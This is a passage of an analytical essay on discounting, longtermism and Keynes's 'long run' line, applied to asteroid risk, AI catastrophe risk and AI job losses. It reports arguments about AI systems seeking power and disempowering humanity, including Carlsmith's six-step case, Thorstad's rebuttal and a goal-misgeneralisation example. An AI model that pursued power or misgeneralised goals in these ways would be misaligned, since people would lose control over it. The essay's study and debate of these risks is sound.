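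Karpf does not need a rising rate either. A constant rate of 1 per cent a year gives people 50 years away 61 per cent of full weight, and people 750 years away less than 0.1 per cent. If the yearly rate rose with distance from the present, generations would disagree about the same choice. We would apply a high rate between 2500 and 2550, because both dates are far from us, but people alive in 2500 would apply a low one. Ramsey pointed out this problem in 1928, using the example of a rate that changes after fifty years. He concluded that only a constant rate lets successive generations share the same preferences.

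The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 for a discount rate that is lower for benefits further in the future. If we think 1 per cent and 5 per cent are equally likely to be the right rate, his method is to average the weights that the two rates give to a future benefit. After 100 years, a benefit keeps 37 per cent of its value at the low rate and less than 1 per cent at the high one. The average is about 19 per cent, which is what a single rate of 1.7 per cent would give. After 500 years the high rate contributes almost nothing to the average, and the equivalent single rate is 1.1 per cent. The further ahead we look, the closer the equivalent rate gets to the lowest rate we think possible.

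Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that Weitzman's result reverses if one compares projects by their value at the end instead of the start. The discount rate then rises towards the highest of the possible values, which is the nearest thing in economics to what Karpf wants. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, reports a widespread consensus that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, though economists disagree about why. Weitzman's argument covers uncertainty about the rate, so it doesn't settle whether we should have any pure time preference. But someone who thinks there is even a small chance that the right rate is zero will give the distant future far more weight than Karpf does.

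### Humanity may die out

"We are all dead" could also be a claim about the whole species. If humanity dies out before 3500, there will be no one alive then for us to help. Even the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought the date of someone's happiness irrelevant to its value, allowed for this uncertainty. The extinction hazard, the chance that humanity ends in a given year if it has survived until then, works just like a discount rate when we calculate the expected value of helping future people. But the reason for this discount is that those people might never exist, and anyone who does exist in 3500 still counts in full.

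A constant hazard of 1 per cent a year gives humanity an expected future of about 100 years. A hazard of 0.01 per cent gives about 10,000. Now suppose we are 90 per cent confident in the higher figure and give the lower one a 10 per cent chance. The expected future is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090 years

and 1,000 of those years come from the possibility we thought unlikely. Averaging the two hazards first would give about 0.9 per cent a year and only 111 years, which is the mistake Weitzman warned against with discount rates. To dismiss the far future on this ground, one has to be almost certain that the hazard will stay high. Believing that it probably will is not enough.

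People can also change the hazard, whereas they cannot change a date. Permanently halving a hazard of 1 per cent a year would double the expected future to about 200 years. A temporary reduction is worth much less. Removing the hazard for a single year adds only about one year to the expected future, whether the usual hazard is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, because the same risk returns the year after.

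The gain from reducing the risk of extinction is very large if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent a year for the next century and 0.01 per cent a year after that. Humanity then has a 37 per cent chance of getting through the century, and an expected future of about 3,700 years. Removing the risk for that century would raise this to about 10,100 years. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks we are in a dangerous period of roughly this kind. Others expect new technologies to keep creating new dangers, in which case the benefit of getting through this century is much smaller. So the risk of extinction is a good reason to doubt the largest longtermist numbers, and also a reason to try to reduce that risk.

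### Keynes on Burke and on remote consequences

Keynes made a stronger objection to sacrificing the present in an unpublished 1904 essay on Edmund Burke, nineteen years before the *Tract*. In the essay, which Eich quotes at length, he agreed with Burke that governments should rarely give up a present benefit for a doubtful future one. He thought our power to predict is too slight, and that "we can never know enough to make the chance worth taking". The new state of affairs must also be enough of an improvement "to make up for the evils of transition". Sullivan (2007), in *Keynes on Burke*, reproduces a passage in which the happiness of "our own contemporaries" is "therefore" our main concern. The "therefore" makes the priority of the present a consequence of our ignorance. Eich likewise finds no suggestion in the essay that future generations matter less.

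Burke had in mind revolutionaries who harmed living people for the sake of a promised society, and Keynes thought that Burke sometimes pushed the principle too far. Greaves and colleagues accept that the long-run value of many actions is hard to predict, but they deny that this is true of every action. They compare the world to a windy putting green, where nobody can predict where a rolling golf ball will be in an hour, but a ball that drops into a hole stays there. Extinction is like the hole, because an extinct species will not recover, whatever the politics of the year 3000. Counting that as a loss does require believing that the lives the species would have had were worth living.

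They illustrate this with a published estimate that a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplied by 100 trillion future people, that reduction is worth 50 million lives, at $400 each. By their figures, the best charities save about four lives for £10,000. At that price, $20 billion would save nearly 6 million people now.

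On these numbers the asteroid system does far better than the present-day charities, but that result depends on the 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts a billion years. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, the system is worth 5 million lives and the charities do slightly better. We have no evidence for choosing between those two estimates. The physics of asteroids is predictable enough, so Keynes's doubt about prediction applies here mainly to the number of future lives at stake.

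Keynes returned to the subject in his 1921 treatise on probability. His teacher G. E. Moore had argued that, since we know nothing of the far future, we cannot say that any act is even probably right. Keynes thought this confused probability with certainty. If one act does more good in the near future, and we have "no means of discriminating" between the distant results of the two, the distant results give us no reason to prefer either, and the first act is probably better. This rule is sensible for most of life, and it favours the present, but it applies only when we cannot tell the distant results apart. Where we do have evidence about remote consequences, as with a large asteroid on a known course, Keynes's reasoning does not justify ignoring them.

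In the same chapter Keynes questioned whether we should always multiply the size of a good by its probability, which is how longtermists get from a one-in-two-million improvement to 50 million lives. He doubted that a huge but very improbable good is worth as much as a smaller, likelier one with the same expected value. He also thought many probabilities have no numerical value, and that the amount of evidence behind an estimate should count as well as the estimate. Other things being equal, he preferred the act with the least risk and the best-known results. By "risk" he meant roughly the sacrifice multiplied by the chance of making it in vain, and for the asteroid system that chance is about 1,999,999 in two million.

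People buy fire insurance knowing that they will probably never claim on it, so a high chance of wasting the money isn't enough reason not to spend it. Keynes admitted that he had no way to measure how much allowance to make for risk or thin evidence. But his test does distinguish between projects that might rank equally if we only multiplied probability by value. An asteroid survey deserves funding today more than a plan to shape the institutions of the year 3000, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, while nobody can predict the effects of a constitution over a thousand years.

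## Does the line give a reason to set aside the risk of catastrophe from AI?

Many AI researchers think that AI could cause a catastrophe within decades, or sooner. Someone who wanted to set that risk aside could use Keynes's line to argue that the danger is far off, that everyone now alive will be dead by then, and that we should therefore focus on the harms AI is doing today.

Karpf comes close to using Keynes's line as a reason to set aside the risk of catastrophe from AI, but never quite does. He quotes the line against the 10,000-year clock, and separately claims that we are "nowhere close" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

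*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, makes a fuller case. It replies to leading figures in the field who had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It argues that such an extinction is very unlikely, and that forecasts of AI become useless as they reach further ahead. Because governments pass only so many laws a year, the four researchers feared that talk of extinction would crowd out work on surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers, though they did not want research on extinction to stop. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is milder. The group takes long-term risks seriously but works on present and near-future ones, and objects to treating AGI as the sole focus.

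The philosopher Huw Price asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) he grants that resources are limited, but thinks this is a reason to study the two together. The contrast between present people and distant danger also depends on the danger being distant.

### How far off is the danger?

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander reversed Keynes's line, heading one section of his post *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* "In The Very Short Run, We're All Dead". He relied on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. A fifty-year-old in 2022 would be eighty in 2052, so Alexander told readers under about fifty that AI with the wrong goals "might kill you and everyone you know". He said much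 the same of pandemics and nuclear war, since most of the projects that longtermists fund in those fields aim to prevent disasters in the next ten to thirty years. People can therefore support these projects without caring about the year 30,000.

Cotra's dates now look late. In November 2026 a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project moved its own dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects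 AGI, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years.

The AI Futures forecast relies heavily on one piece of evidence, an estimate by the research organization METR that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even AI Futures' most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November at under 4 per cent. The group had already moved its dates in the spring, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought one member's date for a lesser milestone, the automation of software engineering, forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the field closely, thinks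 the new forecast goes somewhat too far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half.

Forecasts that move this much deserve some distrust, but recent ones have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of results. The general public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and they overestimated progress only slightly.

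The first premise therefore fails even if the 2027 date is wrong. Someone who is thirty in 2026 will be fifty-six in 2052, the date that Alexander's source thought as likely as not. Discounting hardly helps the argument either, because even at 3 per cent a year, a high rate of pure time preference, a death ten years from now counts for about three-quarters of a death today.

### From AGI to catastrophe

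Forecasting that AGI will come soon is different from forecasting that it will kill people. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until AI reaches some level of ability from the times until humans can no longer change course, AI is visibly in charge, and everyone is dead. He thinks it possible but unlikely that humanity will lose control during 2027. He reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause.

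Estimates of the danger vary widely. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade (*The Problem*, 2024). The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years above 10 per cent, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball reports both remarks and complains that journalists rarely ask where such numbers come from. He thinks the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. His complaint is fair, because these are personal judgements and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against. But the industry's interest in sounding powerful doesn't show that the danger is small.

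Some sceptics reject a version of the danger that careful writers don't defend. Jerry Kaplan, who has worked on AI since the 1970s, says in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) that it is "complete and absolute nonsense" to imagine AI systems coming alive, realizing that people exploit them, and rising up. The usual argument is that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal may try to take power from us even if it never comes alive.

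The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this stronger argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepts that power would help an AI system achieve many goals, but denies that the system would therefore seek it. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Someone who would rob a bank might still not want to rule the world. To predict catastrophe, one has to show that many AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

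Thorstad thinks the evidence that AI systems pick up wrong goals falls well short of that. Researchers trained one simple system to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue keys as a goal in itself, and when there were plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told only to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

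GPT-4o's answer shows that the model can recognize a monstrous plan, something earlier writers feared a machine might be unable to do. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI agent would do if it met obstacles during a long task. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments do not establish that AI will seek catastrophic power. That should make anyone less confident that disaster is coming, but it doesn't show that the chance is one in a million rather than one in fifty.

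Richards and colleagues have a different reason for doubt, which doesn't depend on the date. AI needs people to run power stations, make chips and lay cables, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep us alive. They expect a fully automated economy to take a long time, with many points at which people could step in. This makes sudden extinction less likely. It is less reassuring about a loss of control, since a system could depend on human labour and still be in charge. People would also have to notice each warning in time and act on it.

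Thorstad sets out the case for catastrophe in six steps, following the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Powerful AI agents become feasible, people have strong incentives to build them, safe ones prove much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, some of the dangerous ones seek power, they disempower humanity completely, and this is an existential catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic gives each step a 50 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is then about 1.6 per cent. If such a catastrophe killed all eight billion people now alive, the expected loss would be 125 million lives. So a person can doubt every step and still have reason to worry, even without counting anyone born later.

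### Counting only people alive now

Alexander did a smaller sum of this kind. With about seven billion people alive, cutting the chance that everyone dies by one in a million saves

7,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 7,000 lives

in expectation. He reckoned that the best charities would need about $30 million to save as many, or roughly $4,300 a life. A project that achieves the same cut for less is therefore a better buy for people alive now.

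How hard it is to lower the chance of extinction by one in a million depends on how large that chance is. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the project has to remove one part in 100,000 of the risk, compared with one part in a thousand if the chance is 0.1 per cent. Alexander admits that nobody can reliably calculate such small effects, but he thinks $30 million could probably do much better than one in a million. He may be right, though he offers no evidence.

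The same calculation makes a much weaker case for asteroid deflection. The $20 billion system would cost $400 per life saved if we count 100 trillion future people. If we count only people alive today, it would save about 4,000 lives, at $5 million each. Concern for present people can therefore justify large efforts against a likely danger, but not against a very rare one.

Alexander thought longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" would rarely disagree in practice. To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only present people. A longtermist would choose to remove the risk of war. Alexander doubted anyone would ever face such a choice, and he preferred to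 talk to the general public about existential risk without the philosophy.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote "The Case for Strong Longtermism", disagreed in the comments. He accepted that global catastrophes would deserve far more attention even if people cared only about the next twenty years. But he worried about recruiting people with an argument that leaves out the goal. If campaigners tell people to eat less meat for their health, he wrote, people may eat less beef and more chicken, which is worse if the campaigners' real concern is animals. He thought that people who care only about their own generation may similarly notice how much advanced AI could do for them, perhaps including an immortal life of bliss. If they think the risk is small by comparison, they will "become AI-accelerationists". And if progress in AI slows, they may lose interest in the long-term future.

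Four years later Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about AI, worked out what people alive today might gain from developing AI faster. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", meaning ordinary mortality. Counting only the interests of existing people, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

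For example, suppose people can expect forty more years of life without superintelligence, and a thousand if it goes well and cures ageing. Even with a 90 per cent chance of immediate death, their average remaining life would be a hundred years. To maximise that average, they should accept any risk below 96 per cent. Most people would refuse such a bet, and one good reason is that the nine-hundredth year may matter less to them than the fortieth. If a thousand years are worth only four times as much as forty, the highest acceptable risk falls to 75 per cent. Bostrom's more complex models account for this effect, and for safety research that makes waiting worthwhile.

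Waiting also harms people alive now. Roughly 60 million people, about 0.75 per cent of the population, die each year, and those who die during a pause would miss whatever superintelligence could have done for them. On these rough figures, a year's pause is worth it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. For many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, the best plan was "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

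A longtermist would be willing to wait much longer. A delay of a few decades is almost nothing compared with a possible billion years of human history, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify it. MacAskill's worry has force here, because two people can agree that AI might kill everyone and still disagree about whether to wait two years or fifty if only one of them counts future generations. Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of his analysis. In a note introducing the paper online, he warns that choosing the best date all things considered would mean taking other important factors into account.

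Some people who think about their own survival don't want to hurry. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, worries about being killed by AI before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient accepts the risk of an operation for herself, whereas a company that launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of eight billion people, including twenty-year-olds with far more to lose than the old.

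### Workers in the meantime

The argument about AI that most resembles the one Keynes attacked is about jobs. In a May 2026 essay, *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), denies that AI will cause permanent mass unemployment. He says that people who fear this assume there is a fixed amount of work to be done. He argues that when machines make something cheaper, people want more of it or spend the savings on something else, and this creates new jobs. The share of American workers in farming fell from about a third early in the twentieth century to about 2 per cent in 2017, but people found other work. Travel agencies employ half as many people as in 2000, but the share of the population in work is about the same after adjusting for ageing.

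These comparisons support the long-run claim. They are much less informative about the people who lost their jobs, because they compare totals at two dates. The farming figures span about a century that included the Great Depression. The share of people in work in 2025 doesn't show how long a travel agent dismissed in 2002 looked for another job, or what the new job paid. George quotes Keynes's prediction of a fifteen-hour week, which George thinks was a bad one, rather than his line about the long run. But George's argument has the same form as the one Keynes criticized in the *Tract*, when he objected to economists who described the calm after the storm.

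George does address the storm, in that he expects "painful transitions" and supports retraining. He also cites recent studies that find little effect of AI on total employment so far, with one exception. Stanford researchers found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 per cent relative to others since late 2022, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*. According to the same article, a16z has invested billions in AI companies. That doesn't make George wrong, but if he is, and new jobs come too slowly, millions of other people will depend on unemployment support and retraining schemes that weren't designed for so many.

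The economist Tyler Cowen agrees with George that there will be no mass unemployment, but his emphasis is different. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a talk in which he said that AI would change most jobs and that adjusting would be the hard part. He expects lawyers, consultants and others who followed the old rules of success to lose status, which he thinks hurts more than losing income. Government, universities, health care and charities, which make up 40 to 50 per cent of the American economy by his estimate, will adapt slowly. He therefore expects AI to raise growth only from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year. At that rate the economy would double in 28 years instead of 35, by which time a lawyer who lost her practice at 50 would be 78. Cowen is optimistic about the long run, but he told his audience that "it will feel bad for a while".

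In July more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a short statement called "We Must Act Now". As Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, they say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They say this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, with large-scale job losses as well as large gains in living standards. They also say that economists, governments and technology leaders must start now to build the institutions to steer it.

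The signatories are concerned with the transition, and its speed is the best reason to doubt George's argument from history. An economy that can move a third of its workers out of farming over a century may not manage a similar change in ten years. Anton Korinek, one of the statement's organizers, also doubts the long-run claim. He has argued that if companies succeed in building AGI, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy", in which case there may be no new jobs at the end of the transition. George's examples can't rule this out, because tractors and spreadsheets left plenty of work that only people could do.

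But the statement proposes no particular policy. In 1923 Keynes told the Bank of England which quantities to change and in which direction. The economists of 2026 have agreed only that someone needs to work out the equivalent for AI, and they don't yet have good measures to work from. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed each job is to AI and found they differ most for the jobs people think are most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.
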